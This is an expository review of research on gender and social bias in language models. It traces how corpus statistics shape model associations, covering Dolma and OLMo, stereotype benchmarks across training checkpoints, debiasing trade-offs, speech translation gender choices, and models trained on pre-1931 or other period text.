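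In *Bias in Bios* (2019), De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues tested how deleting explicit gender markers from biographies affects classifiers that predict a person's occupation. They collected 397,340 biographies covering 28 occupations and trained three kinds of classifier. For each occupation, they compared the share of women and the share of men whom the classifier identified correctly. The classifiers tended to do better on whichever gender was more common in the job, and the correlation between this gap and the share of women in the job was between 0.82 and 0.86. Deleting first names, pronouns and titles such as "Mrs" narrowed the gaps and lowered the correlation to between 0.71 and 0.74. The researchers compare the deletion to the curtain in a blind orchestra audition, where the sound of a player's shoes can still reveal their gender.

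In a more recent study, *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?*, Leininger, Veit and colleagues (2026) gave language models 30 real job-seeker profiles, each paired with 40 invented names, and asked for a German résumé for every pair. They deleted the names, converted gendered job titles to a common form, and trained a simple classifier to guess whether the original name was male or female. The classifier was right 82.5% of the time for résumés by GPT-4o-mini, 87.7% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 67% for the small model Qwen3-8B, compared with 50% by chance.

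The best clue to gender was a gender-neutral word for a specialist, *Fachkraft*, which the models used more for women. For men, GPT-4o-mini more often used a gendered equivalent, and Gemini more often used *Profi*. Perhaps the models used *Fachkraft* for women because *Fachfrau* sounds awkward, while *Fachmann* sounds natural for a man. Ethnicity was much harder to recover, with accuracy close to chance for all three models, so the degree of redundancy varies. Leininger and colleagues also point out that recoverable gender is only a precondition for discrimination and doesn't show that any employer's system discriminates.

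Other studies give a mixed picture:

- Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, added hobbies, languages and activities to 100 neutral Singaporean résumés without names. Models could infer gender from the hobbies and activities, and they favoured résumés with markers of Chinese and Caucasian men.
- Alexander, Pal and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying and Mitigating Gender Cues in Academic Recommendation Letters*, trained classifiers on 8,992 letters for medical residency applicants after removing explicit signs of gender. The best accuracy was 68%. But 69% of the letters were for men, so always guessing "man" would have scored slightly higher. Their other measures suggest that some signal remained, though not a strong one.
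- *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) found that five models favoured women when judging Japanese résumés, and that removing the name removed nearly all of this effect. The experiment varied the names on otherwise matched résumés, so it left few other clues for the models to use.

There is good evidence that when people or models write freely about someone, the text reveals that person's gender through more than pronouns. The evidence is weaker for standardised documents. Deleting "he" and "she" is therefore rarely enough to hide gender, though a model that could infer it won't necessarily act on it.

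### Stereotypes mixed with facts and grammar

Some of the gender associations a model learns are correct. To understand "Maria thanked David because he had fixed her sink", it has to associate the name Maria with women and David with men. A model that treated pregnancy as equally likely for men and women would give poor medical answers. The model learns to associate "nurse" with "she" from the same training on the same kind of text, and nothing in the corpus marks that association as the one to discard.

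Blunt attempts to remove bias can make a model's answers less accurate. Wang and colleagues tested four prompts meant to reduce bias on three large models, using questions where the right answer depends on a real difference between groups. The prompts made the answers worse in nearly every case. For example, a model might correctly answer that women are overrepresented in an occupation, but when told to be fair, answer that neither men nor women are. The prompts did more damage on questions of value than on questions of fact.

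Deleting the information from the text causes other problems. Anthis and colleagues give the example of a sentence about Alice, who finds a trip to South America easy because she grew up in Portugal. Deleting "Portugal" makes the sentence ungrammatical, while replacing it with "a country" removes the hint that Alice went to Brazil, where people speak Portuguese.

The problem is worse in many languages because their grammar requires a gender. In English, "The engineer is tired" doesn't indicate the engineer's gender, but a Spanish speaker has to choose between *El ingeniero está cansado* and *La ingeniera está cansada*, which differ in three of their four words. Translation can force a similar choice. The Turkish sentence *o bir doktor* can mean "he is a doctor" or "she is a doctor", and Google Translate has dealt with this by offering both.

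Spanish uses the masculine plural for mixed groups as well as for men, so *los profesores* can mean male teachers or teachers in general. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Measure Gender Representation Bias* (Derner, Sansalvador de la Fuente and colleagues, 2024) used a language model to label the words for people in samples from four Spanish corpora. The ratio of masculine to feminine words was between 4 to 1 and 6 to 1, compared with between 2 to 1 and 3 to 1 in corpora of Valencian, a related language. These figures include masculine plurals that may refer to women too, so they partly measure grammar rather than who appears in the text. This makes the skew hard to remove, because a developer who cut the number of masculine words would be changing ordinary grammar as well as reducing the under-representation of women.

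This is a strong argument against removing everything to do with gender, but a much weaker one against removing a particular association. A model can link the name David with men without also linking engineering with men.

### Neutral words are scarce

A model learns a usage from examples. Singular "they" is common for an unknown person ("someone left their umbrella"), but it is probably rare in most corpora for a named one ("Maria said they would be late"). If one suitable sentence in 1,000 uses it, a model that matches the corpus will use it at the same rate. Singular "they" can also be ambiguous. In "Maria met the engineers before they left", most readers will take "they" to mean the engineers.

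Neutral wording can be awkward for researchers too. Alexander and colleagues considered replacing all gendered words in their recommendation letters with neutral ones, but worried that this would disrupt the grammar. They changed the male words to female ones, so every applicant became "she". Anthis and colleagues suggest that in languages with gendered nouns, neutrality may require entirely new vocabulary, for which an existing corpus would contain almost no examples.

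This is the easiest of the arguments to overcome. Developers can write or generate sentences with the forms they want, and "they" is already a familiar word with familiar grammar. But even a common neutral word stops being neutral if writers use it mainly for one gender, as the German *Fachkraft* shows.

### Avoiding a view may require knowing it

Suppose someone comments "Shouldn't you be in the kitchen?" under a photograph of a female engineer, and a user asks a model whether the comment is offensive. A model that had never learned the stereotype about women and kitchens might read the comment literally and miss the insult. Wang and colleagues similarly argue that the association between women and shopping may seem harmful in itself, but a model needs it to recognise the stereotype.

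A model can reproduce a repugnant view just by knowing it, but to avoid the view it must also judge reliably when to use that knowledge, and models often seem to fail at this. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, suggest that models know about many relevant group differences but fall back on treating everyone alike because it is simpler. They had models first decide whether a situation called for equal or different treatment, and then answer the question. This method scored best at recognising relevant differences in 28 of the 40 combinations of ten models and four question sets, even though one of the rival methods used examples from the test itself.

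So the model already had some of the knowledge it seemed to lack. The two steps didn't fully solve the problem, since giving the model the correct answer to the first sometimes didn't improve its answer to the second. Zhang and colleagues were also testing value judgements whose right answers people disagree about, such as whether a profession should try to recruit more Black Americans.

The argument is a convincing case against keeping a model ignorant of prejudice. But it gives no reason to accept prejudiced output, because a model can recognise an insult without being likely to write one.

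### How much removal has to cost

These arguments show that removing a bias can make a model's predictions worse, but not that removal is impossible. The loss in accuracy can be close to zero when the skewed clue is unrelated to the task. If a program checks whether code runs, and code by men and women runs equally often, Zhao and Gordon's lower bound is zero. In the biographies experiment, deleting names and pronouns left the classifiers' overall accuracy about the same. The 0.28-bit loss matters only to someone who wants to predict the corpus, and a user who asks for a story about an engineer loses nothing if the engineer is a woman half the time.

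*Measuring and Reducing Gendered Correlations in Pre-trained Models* (Webster, Wang and colleagues, 2020) provides some of the best evidence for this reply. It compares how well two sizes of ALBERT, an early masked model, work out whom a pronoun refers to. The model with the stronger gender association was no more accurate. Both scored 0.92 for accuracy, but the correlation between a model's tendency to link "she" to a profession and the share of women in it was 0.28 for one and 0.50 for the other.

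They then trained a version of BERT, a similar model, with counterfactual data augmentation, which adds copies of training sentences with the gendered words swapped. Three tests gave these results, where a skew of zero means no association between gender and profession:

| Test | Skew before | Skew after | Performance before | Performance after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging whether two sentences are similar | 0.56 | 0.06 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
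| Working out whom a pronoun refers to | 0.37 | 0.25 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Identifying occupations from biographies | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.87 | 0.87 |

The first skew almost disappeared with no measurable drawback, and the second fell by about a third with very little. The third didn't improve, which fits the argument about redundant clues. Real biographies contain many signs of gender that a list of word pairs doesn't cover. Webster and colleagues also found that training only on the swapped sentences could produce the opposite association. Further training on an ordinary task brought back some of the original skew, but less than the untreated model showed.

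A small amount of text can shift a model's output. Derner and colleagues briefly trained three open models further on 5,000 sentences from stories about women. The models' own stories had mentioned more men than women, but after this training the split was close to even. Training on a balanced set of stories moved them only part of the way. An even split can still hide stereotypes, since a story with five male doctors and five female nurses would count as balanced. The performance tests in the BERT experiment could also have missed damage to the facts that are hardest to separate from stereotypes, because they covered only three tasks, none designed to check what the model knew about pregnancy, law or medicine.

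## Tracing associations from an open corpus into a model

If a model's associations come from its corpus, a researcher who has both should be able to count words in the corpus and find matching patterns in the model. For years this was rarely possible, because few developers released their training data.

### From word vectors to a small language model

The earliest evidence came from word vectors, lists of numbers that a program assigns so that words used in similar contexts get similar lists. In 2016, Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues showed that arithmetic on these vectors could complete "man is to computer programmer as woman is to" with "homemaker". A year later, Aylin Caliskan, Joanna Bryson and Arvind Narayanan published a test of how close two sets of words, such as men's and women's names, are to two others, such as words about careers and family. The vectors showed biases that psychologists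 had already measured in people. The program had learned only from which words appear near each other, so these findings were about the text as much as the vectors.

In *The Birth of Bias*, van der Wal, Jumelet and colleagues (2022) studied how such associations form by training a small LSTM, an older type of language model, on about 90 million tokens of Wikipedia. The model went through the text 40 times, and they saved copies of it during training. In each copy, they measured how far the vectors for 54 occupations leaned towards female or male words.

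The model first had to learn gender itself. After about four passes through the text, a single number in each word's vector was enough to tell words like "daughter" from words like "son" about 90% of the time. That number mainly marked words as female, as if male were the default. (Removing the gender information from the vectors also reduced the model's bias on a sentence-similarity test.)

The model learned gender associations for different occupations at different speeds. It associated "nurse" with women earlier than "receptionist", perhaps because "nurse" appears 783 times in the corpus and "receptionist" only 66 times. Early in training, an occupation's frequency best predicted its bias, but later the gendered words near it mattered more.

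By the end of training, the correlation between the model's associations and the real proportions of men and women in each job was about 0.4. Van der Wal and colleagues also counted how often each occupation appeared near male and female words in the corpus, adjusting for how common the words were. Those counts had a slightly lower correlation with the workforce, 0.33. The model learned about the workforce only from text, so it may have picked up signals there that the counts miss. But with 54 occupations, a difference that small could easily be due to chance.

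### Gender and occupation in Dolma and OLMo-7B

Thaler and colleagues made a similar comparison on a much larger scale, using Dolma and OLMo-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model trained on it. For each of 220 occupations, they took a sample of 100,000 documents and looked for sentences that contain both the occupation and a gendered word such as "she" or "uncle". They then gave the model 23 openings, such as "On a typical day, the engineer", and generated 50 continuations of each under every decoding setting.

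They counted a text as female if all its gendered words were female and as male if all were male, and they discarded the rest. This rule is crude, since it discards "The engineer phoned her husband" for containing both "her" and "husband".

Their first measure is the distance from an even split. If 80% of the texts about an occupation are male, the distance is 0.3. The average distance was 0.25 in Dolma and 0.35 in the model's output. Only 28 of the 220 occupations leaned female in Dolma, and the most female was "homemaker", at 84.8%.

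The second measure is the average change in women's share between the corpus and the output:

$$\frac{1}{|O|}\sum_{o \in O}\left(GP_o - TS_o\right)$$

Here $O$ is the set of occupations, $TS_o$ is the percentage of female texts for occupation $o$ in the training data, and $GP_o$ is the percentage in the generated text. The result was −8.5 percentage points, so women appeared even less often in the generated text than in the training data.

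| Sector | Distance from even, Dolma | Distance from even, OLMo-7B | Change in women's share (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction | 0.37 | 0.43 | −7.3 |
| Farming, fishing and forestry | 0.21 | 0.35 | −15.7 |
| Healthcare practitioners | 0.09 | 0.20 | −12.6 |
| Personal care | 0.08 | 0.02 | −5.6 |
| Cleaning | 0.02 | 0.04 | +2.7 |
| Overall average | 0.25 | 0.35 | −8.5 |

The model's output seems to shift toward men in general, rather than exaggerate the stereotype of each job. Women's share fell in 21 of the 22 sectors, with cleaning the only exception. It fell even in personal care, although Dolma's text on hairdressers, nannies and similar workers leans female. A model that exaggerated stereotypes would have raised women's share there.

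The decoding methods described earlier probably explain little of this, since the decoding setting and the type of prompt together accounted for only about 2% of the variation in women's share.

A mismatch between the prompts and the corpus might explain more. The prompts mention a worker without a name, while an article about a female engineer often starts with her name. If writers use "he" more often for unnamed engineers than for engineers in general, a model that had learned the corpus perfectly would do the same after these prompts, and would appear to amplify the bias when compared with the corpus as a whole. The output was more skewed than the sampled text, but that doesn't establish that the model distorted what it learned.

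Thaler and colleagues also tested two versions of the model after post-training. Women's share was 10.5 points above the corpus figure in the version with only supervised fine-tuning, and 27.1 points above it in the version that also had preference training. The second version's average distance from an even split was 0.25, the same as Dolma's, but most occupations now had a female majority instead of a male one. Some of the old pattern remained, as women's share rose by 52 points in the life and social sciences but by only 10 in construction. Part of the change may also come from the prompts, because these versions got requests such as "Describe a specific person who is an engineer" instead of text to continue.

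### When stereotypes appear during training

Testing only a finished model can't show when it learned an association, so Yahia and colleagues tested over 780 checkpoints from several families of open models, mostly on the revised CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet. The table shows results for one of them, OLMo 2 1B, at different points in training. The language score is roughly the probability the model gives the correct last word of a passage, where 1 is perfect.

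| Stage of training | Stereotype score, all CrowS-Pairs | Stereotype score, gender pairs | Language score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 46.1% | 56.9% | 0.00 |
| 0.5% of pretraining | 54.9% | 59.7% | 0.07 |
| 6.8% of pretraining | 58.1% | 63.4% | 0.15 |
| End of pretraining | 59.7% | 64.7% | 0.21 |
| End of midtraining | 59.8% | 62.2% | 0.18 |
| Finished assistant | 59.7% | 65.6% | 0.16 |

The sharpest rise came within the first 6.8% of pretraining, and nearly two-thirds of the total increase in the overall score had happened by the 0.5% mark. At that point the model was still poor at predicting the last word of a passage, but it had already learned many of the stereotypes it would end up with.

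The overall stereotype score and the language score rose together, with a correlation of 0.90 across 40 pretraining checkpoints. For the gender pairs alone, the correlation was 0.58. The overall correlation fits the idea that the model learns stereotypes as part of learning language, but it isn't strong evidence, because almost any two things a model learns quickly will correlate.

The gender results are generally less clear than the overall ones. With only 320 gender pairs, chance can move a score by about five points, and OLMo 2 1B's score moved between 61% and 65% during the rest of pretraining without a clear trend. Pythia 1B, another model in the study, had a gender score of 57.8% before training and 58.4% after, while its overall score rose from 43.6% to 55.9%. Pythia may still have learned gender stereotypes, but this test can't distinguish them from the quirks of an untrained model.

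A third benchmark, BBQ, asks multiple-choice questions about people from different groups. Many early checkpoints had bias scores close to zero, partly because some models favoured one answer letter regardless of the question. The stereotyped answers are spread evenly across the letters, so favouring one letter produces a score near zero whether or not the model is biased.

### Counting which words go together

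To link the stereotypes to the text, Yahia and colleagues used pointwise mutual information, or PMI. It measures how often two words appear together, given how common each of them is:

$$\mathrm{PMI}(u,v) = \log_2\frac{P(u,v)}{P(u)\,P(v)}$$

In the StereoSet item from earlier, the stereotype of girls is "soft" and its opposite is "determined". Suppose that "soft" appears 80,000 times in a corpus and "determined" 20,000 times, and that 800 mentions of "girls" have "soft" within 40 words and 200 have "determined". The two words then have equal PMI with "girls", because each appears near it in the same proportion, even though the raw count for "soft" is four times as high. If 3,200 mentions of "girls" had "soft" nearby, its PMI would be 2 higher, because $\log_2 4 = 2$.

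For each test item, they subtracted the PMI of the opposite from the PMI of the stereotype. They then checked whether the model favoured the stereotype more on items with a larger difference, after adjusting for word frequency and sentence length. This is the correlation mentioned earlier. It appeared by step 2,000 and remained fairly stable through midtraining and post-training. It was positive for most types of bias in both OLMo 2 1B and Pythia 1B, so no single type was responsible for it.

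PMI is a crude measure. It treats "girls are soft" and "girls are not soft" alike, and it counts words 40 places apart even when they are unrelated. The counts also came from samples of each corpus. Finding a correlation despite these limits suggests a real connection, but it doesn't show that the model learned from these word pairs.

### Different seeds and different data

Two models trained on the same text can turn out differently because training begins from random parameters and presents the text in a random order. A number called the seed determines both. PolyPythias, a 2025 collection of models, repeats the Pythia training with different seeds. Yahia and colleagues tested ten versions of a 410-million-parameter model.

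The models' final scores on the gender pairs ranged from 56.9% to 61.3%, although all were trained on the same text. The range for physical appearance was wider, 45.8% to 65.3%, partly because that category has only 72 pairs. Choosing the seed with the most neutral score wouldn't help a developer much, because the most neutral seed on CrowS-Pairs was not the most neutral on StereoSet.

The next comparison used 25 one-billion-parameter models that differed only in their training data, which makes it closer to an experiment than the other comparisons. The table gives the standard deviation of the scores, in percentage points, across seeds and across data recipes.

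| Test | Across 10 seeds | Across 25 data recipes |
|---|---|---|
| CrowS-Pairs, all | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| CrowS-Pairs, gender | 1.3 | 2.8 |
| StereoSet, all | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| StereoSet, gender | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| StereoSet, professions | 1.2 | 0.8 |

Changing the data clearly affected the CrowS-Pairs gender scores, but scores on StereoSet's profession items varied less across recipes than across seeds. The comparison is rough because the two sets of models differ in size. The recipes are also similar, since all of them use large collections of mostly ordinary text and none was meant to change how that text treats gender.

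Removing Reddit from Dolma brought the gender scores closer to 50% on both benchmarks, but it moved the race scores in opposite directions and hardly changed the overall CrowS-Pairs score (56.2% with Reddit and 56.3% without). Each recipe also had only one model. If the gender score varies by 1.3 points between seeds, as in the smaller models, reliably detecting a two-point effect would take about seven models with Reddit and seven without.

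One kind of filtering had a larger effect. One recipe filtered a web corpus called DCLM-Baseline, keeping only the 3% of documents that a classifier for educational text ranked highest. The overall CrowS-Pairs score was 52.0%, compared with 59.2% for the unfiltered corpus, a difference too large to be explained by the choice of test items. On StereoSet, the difference was only two points and could be due to chance. Perhaps educational text contains fewer of the blunt stereotypes in CrowS-Pairs but many of the same everyday associations.

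Other filters were less consistent. Keeping the top 10% of documents as ranked by a general quality classifier raised the CrowS-Pairs score by 3.7 points for one corpus and lowered it by 1.9 for another. Data that a classifier rates as high-quality is therefore not necessarily less stereotyped.

### Swapping internal states before and after post-training

OLMo 2 1B's overall stereotype score barely changed during post-training. To find out whether its internal processing had changed, Yahia and colleagues used activation patching, which copies part of a model's internal activity from one run into another. For the sentence about girls, it works like this:

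1. The model reads the sentence with "soft" and with "determined". The researchers record how much it favours "soft", and save its internal state at every word and every layer (the successive stages of processing).
2. They add random noise to the vector for "girls" and run both sentences again. The model can no longer tell so easily whom the sentence is about, and its preference for "soft" usually weakens.
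3. They repeat the noisy run but put back one saved state, such as the state at "girls" after the first layer. If the preference returns, that state carries information on which the preference depends.

The result is the fraction of the lost preference that comes back:

$$\frac{\text{restored} - \text{noisy}}{\text{clean} - \text{noisy}}$$

On the gender items, restoring the state at the group word after the first layer recovered 70% of the lost preference in OLMo 2 1B before post-training and 69% after it. Swapping in the state from the other version, in either direction, worked almost as well as restoring the model's own. The same was true for small Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2 models.

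Post-training also had little effect on the strength of the preferences. On gender, they became 8% stronger in OLMo 2, 2% stronger in Qwen2.5 and 0.4% weaker in Llama 3.2. On professions, the changes ranged from a 14% increase to a 9% decrease.

These results support only limited conclusions. After the first layer, the state at "girls" probably does little more than identify the word, which any useful assistant must still recognise. The noise removed only about 40% of OLMo 2's preference on the gender items. Much of the rest may be unrelated to girls, since a model could assign "soft" a higher probability than "determined" in that sentence whoever it was about.

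Yahia and colleagues found that ordinary post-training left these associations in place. Because that training wasn't designed to remove them, the result doesn't establish their conclusion that effective debiasing has to happen during pretraining. Thaler and colleagues found that post-training greatly changed how often an earlier OLMo model wrote about women. Both results could be right. Yahia and colleagues measured the probabilities of ready-made sentences, whereas Thaler and colleagues examined text the model wrote itself, and post-training can change what a model writes without changing those probabilities very much.

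### A model that doesn't follow its word counts

The evidence so far suggests that models broadly follow the text they learn from, but speech translation is a counterexample. The English sentence "I have become a student" doesn't indicate the speaker's gender, but an Italian translation must use *diventata* for a woman or *diventato* for a man. The speaker's voice may give a clue.

In *Voice, Bias, and Coreference*, Conti, Fucci and colleagues (2025) studied models that translate English speech into Spanish, French and Italian. They chose models trained on a single public dataset so they could count how often each word appeared there in its masculine and feminine forms. On average, the masculine form made up about 70% of the total.

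Across Italian, Spanish and French, the main model chose the more common form of a word only 56% to 59% of the time. If it had simply learned which form was more common, it should have chosen that form nearly every time. In Italian, 140 of the 152 words it made feminine appear more often in the masculine form, and the results for Spanish and French were similar.

The speaker's voice explains much of this. Conti and colleagues masked small parts of the audio to see which could reverse the model's choice of gender. The most important part was often the word "I", which has no gender in writing but carries the speaker's voice. In one example, the training data had the masculine *diventato* 57% of the time, and the model without audio gave it 85%. With the audio of the woman speaking, the model gave the feminine *diventata* 99%.

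This is consistent with the argument that models learn the frequencies in their data. The training data pairs each translation with a recording, so the relevant frequency is how often a word is feminine when the speaker sounds like a woman. Counting only the written words leaves out the voice and gives the wrong prediction.

Without the audio, the main model gave masculine forms an average probability of 74% to 81%, more than their share of the training data. This resembles OLMo-7B's general shift towards men. But three models of another design, one for each target language, gave masculine forms only 63% or 64%, so models don't necessarily exaggerate the majority. The test is also artificial because it replaces the audio with a string of zeros, which was never used as input in training.

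The masculine default still affected the finished translations. The main model chose the right gender for 91% to 94% of words about men, but only 77% to 81% of words about women.

### What a correlation can show

A correlation between a corpus and a model is better evidence of cause than most correlations, because the corpus comes first and a base model learns about nurses and engineers from nothing else. When the model's associations match those in the corpus across hundreds of occupations, they almost certainly came from the text.

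A correlation doesn't show which text was responsible. Texts that put "girls" near "soft" probably have other things in common, such as their topics, authors and period, and the model could have learned the stereotype from any of these. Deleting every sentence that contains both words might therefore do little to remove the stereotype.

Correlation also ignores the overall level. Suppose that women make up 60%, 40% and 20% of the people in a corpus's texts about three occupations, and 30%, 20% and 10% in a model's output. The correlation is 1, although the model has halved women's share in every occupation. Thaler and colleagues found a milder version of this in OLMo-7B, whose output correlated strongly with Dolma but contained fewer women.

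A weak correlation doesn't rule out the corpus as a cause either. The speech translation model learned to use voices from its training data, but a researcher who only counted words would have concluded that the data hardly mattered.

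## Models trained on the text of one period or community

Removing Reddit from a corpus, or filtering the corpus more strictly, leaves much of the text unchanged. Replacing the whole corpus is a stronger test. Suppose two models are alike except that one trains only on text from before 1931 and the other only on the modern web. If they give different answers about whether married women should have jobs, the text is the likely cause. This is a natural experiment, since the corpora differ for historical reasons, not because a researcher made them differ.

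Asking a modern model to play someone from the past is easier than training a new model on period text, but the modern model has also learned from later writing. Kocur (2026), in *Wieszcz-XIX*, shows the effect on Polish spelling. Around 1900, many words that now end in "-cja" often ended in "-cya". Kocur gave two modern Polish models a heading that called for newspaper text from 1905 in the spelling of the day, and they still used the newer form in 97% and 98% of such words. The figure was 33% in real text from the period and 27% in the output of a model that Kocur trained from scratch on such text.

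### talkie and its modern twin

*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes one of the largest historical models, which has 13 billion parameters. Levine and colleagues trained it on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court cases. They chose the end of 1930 as the cutoff because US copyright on earlier works has expired. They also trained a "modern twin" on FineWeb, a collection of modern web pages, using the same architecture and amount of computation.

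The twins are close to what a natural experiment needs, but Levine and colleagues compare them only on ability. They found that talkie did about as well as its twin on basic language and number tasks but worse on knowledge. Removing questions that would have made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap. Their only comment on values is a warning that talkie reflects the culture of its texts and can produce offensive output.

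Transcription errors would complicate even a comparison of the twins' values, because software transcribed the old pages, often badly. In tests by Levine and colleagues, a model learned only 30% as efficiently from conventional machine transcriptions as from human ones, and about 70% as efficiently after some simple cleaning. Yahia and colleagues found that stereotype scores tend to rise as a model learns language, so a garbled corpus could make a model look less biased just because it had learned less.

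### Moral verdicts from talkie and GPT-5.5

Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026), in *Time Machine Experiments*, compared talkie's moral verdicts with those of GPT-5.5, a modern assistant from OpenAI. They turned questions from long-running American opinion polls into sentences that stop just before the verdict. A 1936 question about wives' jobs, for example, became a sentence beginning "A married woman taking a paying job". The model completed each sentence with a one-word judgement, then gave a reason in response to a second prompt. The researchers repeated this 25 times for each sentence and generally counted the model's most frequent side as its position.

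The twelve items were:

- married women's paid work and women in high political office
- contraception, abortion and sex before marriage
- same-sex relations and the employment of openly gay teachers
- interracial marriage
- the death penalty, euthanasia and the spanking of children
- police permits for buying guns

The two models took opposite sides on ten of the twelve. The paper doesn't identify the ten, but its examples include talkie outputs that defend the death penalty and spanking and judge interracial marriage unfavourably.

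The two models probably disagree less about morality in general than ten out of twelve suggests. Yakura and colleagues chose contested topics and took four of the items from a survey whose questions they had ranked by how far public opinion had moved since the 1970s. They also made GPT-5.5 choose between two positions, because in 94 of 300 trial answers it had commented on the question instead of taking a side. The models differ in size, style and training as well as in the age of their text, and Yakura and colleagues suggest talkie's twin as a closer comparison.

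It is also unclear which version of talkie the study tested. The model card for talkie-lm's *talkie-1930-13b-base* lists the base model and an instruction-tuned version separately. One appendix describes the deployed system as instruction-tuned, but another describes the historical model as having no instruction tuning.

The difference matters because modern AI helped train the instruction-tuned version. Levine and colleagues started its post-training with examples from old etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias. They then used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge talkie's answers for preference training, and finished with conversations between talkie and Claude Opus 4.6. They acknowledge that such feedback inevitably makes the model's behaviour less true to its period. After this kind of training, an earlier version answered in listicles. If the training also affected talkie's verdicts, it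 probably made them more modern, in which case the gap between 1930 and today would be larger than the study found.

To check talkie's positions, Yakura and colleagues compared eight of them with the oldest available Gallup polls, which date from the 1930s to the 1960s. The model agreed with the majority on five. The mismatches are hard to interpret because the model might be wrong about 1930, opinion might have changed by the time of the poll, or published writers might have disagreed with the public.

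In the study's main experiment, 240 participants rated how much people a century ago valued being good. The rating fell from 5.49 to 4.66 out of 7 among those who talked with talkie, but hardly changed among those who talked with GPT-5.5.

### Other historical models

*A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) introduces TypewriterLM, which was trained mostly on books from Harvard's library. *History LLMs* (Göttlich, Loibner and Voth) discusses Ranke-4B, a family of models with several cutoffs. *Lüshi-1840* (Liu, 2026) describes a model of classical Chinese. The table compares these models with talkie and Kocur's Polish models; the figures for Ranke-4B are from Kocur.

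| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Text |
|---|---|---|---|
| talkie | 13 billion | 260 billion | English, before 1931 |
| TypewriterLM | 7.2 billion | 54 billion | English, 1700–1913 |
| Ranke-4B | 4 billion | 80 billion | Cutoffs from 1913 to 1946 |
| Wieszcz-XIX (three models) | 47 to 349 million | 6.7 billion | Polish, 1800–1918 |
| Lüshi-1840 | 983 million | 1.2 billion | Chinese, before 1840 |

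These sources discuss gender, ethnicity and hierarchy mostly in very general terms. Luo and colleagues warn that TypewriterLM reflects "one possible 1913 worldview" and may produce text that is offensive today. Göttlich and colleagues state that Ranke-4B reproduces the beliefs and moral judgements of its period more reliably than a prompted modern model, but they include no sample answers in their article and refer readers to the project's repository for detailed results. Liu notes in a single sentence that Lüshi-1840 reproduces its sources' offensive views on gender, ethnicity and social rank. These statements are plausible, but none includes a measurement.

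Kocur first gave two of his models a phrase that newspapers of the time used for debates about Jews in Galicia, then a province of Austria-Hungary. The smaller model continued with a hostile stereotype. The larger one imitated a demographic report, with invented figures that contradict each other. Since the prompt had already raised the subject, this shows only that the models can write such text.

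Kocur then tried neutral prompts, taken from documents that name no national, ethnic or religious group. The largest model wrote 2,577 continuations, and a word list flagged the 320 (12.4%) that mentioned such a group. He read 32 of these in random order and judged three (9%) to be prejudiced, but with so few examples the true share could be from about 3% to 24%. If that range applies to all the flagged texts, between 0.4% and 3% of everything the model wrote after a neutral prompt was prejudiced. This fits the argument that a base model has learned many voices and uses the hostile ones mainly when the context elicits them.

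Reading more of the texts by machine would not have settled the matter. Kocur gave five modern language models his written definition of prejudice and an almost identical set of 301 texts. The share in which they found prejudice ranged from 6.3% to 39.9%, or from about 19 texts to 120. A survey that relied on one model could therefore be off by a large factor without anyone noticing.

Kocur's screen covered only his own models, so it doesn't show how a modern Polish model would do on the same prompts. Standard benchmarks such as CrowS-Pairs would not help much either because, as he points out, they contain modern stereotypes in modern language. An experiment by Luo and colleagues suggests how much the language alone can affect results. They had Claude rewrite everyday reasoning questions in the style of the 1800s. TypewriterLM's accuracy rose from 36% to 40%, while that of Qwen3-4B, a modern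 model, fell from 66% to 54%. Scores on a bias test could shift in the same way for reasons unrelated to bias.

### Models trained on one group's text

A related method starts with an existing model and trains it further on the text of one group. In 2023, Shangbin Feng and colleagues did this with two early models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, using news and social media from the American left, centre and right. On a political questionnaire, the models generally moved towards the politics of the added text, though mostly by small amounts. As hate-speech detectors, the left-leaning versions tended to be better at spotting attacks on minorities, and the right-leaning ones at spotting attacks on white people and men. Because each set of versions started from the same model, the added text must have caused most of the difference. But the models had already learned from a large general corpus, which may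 be why they moved so little. (An experiment with posts from the forum 4chan, covered in a later section, adds the text during pretraining instead.)

Madhusudan, Morabito and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuned LLMs are "Time Capsules" for Tracking Societal Bias Through Books*, divided 593 popular novels by decade, from the 1950s to the 2010s, and tuned three modern models on each decade. They then had each version complete sentences such as "The CEO of the company I am interviewing for is" 50 times, and used GPT-4 to classify the answers. Here are some of the results for Llama 3:

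| Answer | 1950s | 1970s | 1990s | 2010s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The CEO is a woman | 8% | 8% | 12% | 22% |
| The CEO is a man | 60% | 62% | 36% | 42% |
| The mathematician is Black | 28% | 28% | 28% | 6% |
| The mathematician is white | 20% | 24% | 20% | 10% |
| The person defacing a monument is Muslim | 22% | 18% | 26% | 48% |

The rise in female CEOs, from 4 answers out of 50 to 11, is what one would expect, but it could be partly chance. The changes for the mathematician and the vandal are large enough that chance is unlikely to explain them.

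It is less clear that these patterns come from the novels. Madhusudan and colleagues read the fall in Black mathematicians as a sign of poor representation in recent fiction. For that to be right, the bestsellers of the 1950s would have to suggest Black mathematicians more often than white ones, which seems very unlikely. The answers may instead come partly from Llama's original post-training. The CEO result has a similar problem. When Madhusudan and colleagues tried an older method based on word vectors, they found that the term "CEO" did not occur in the 1950s novels. They count it as an advantage that their own method still gives an answer, but that answer must come either from related words, such as "boss", or from what the model had learned before it was trained on the novels.

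The paper's main argument that the novels shaped the answers is that the three models gave similar answers after tuning. Averaged over all the decades, each made the nurse a woman 69% to 73% of the time. But many models do that without being trained on any of these novels, and the share of female CEOs still ranged from 10% for Llama to 26% for Gemini.

Training from scratch avoids this uncertainty, though it requires a lot of text. In *GPT and Prejudice*, Mahran and Simbeck (2025) trained a small model on only 37 novels by ten women, including Jane Austen, George Eliot and the Brontës. To see what it had learned, they used sparse autoencoders, networks that break a model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. They ran 665 short phrases about themes such as marriage, wealth and duty through the model and noted which features became active. The most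 stable themes were gender and kinship.

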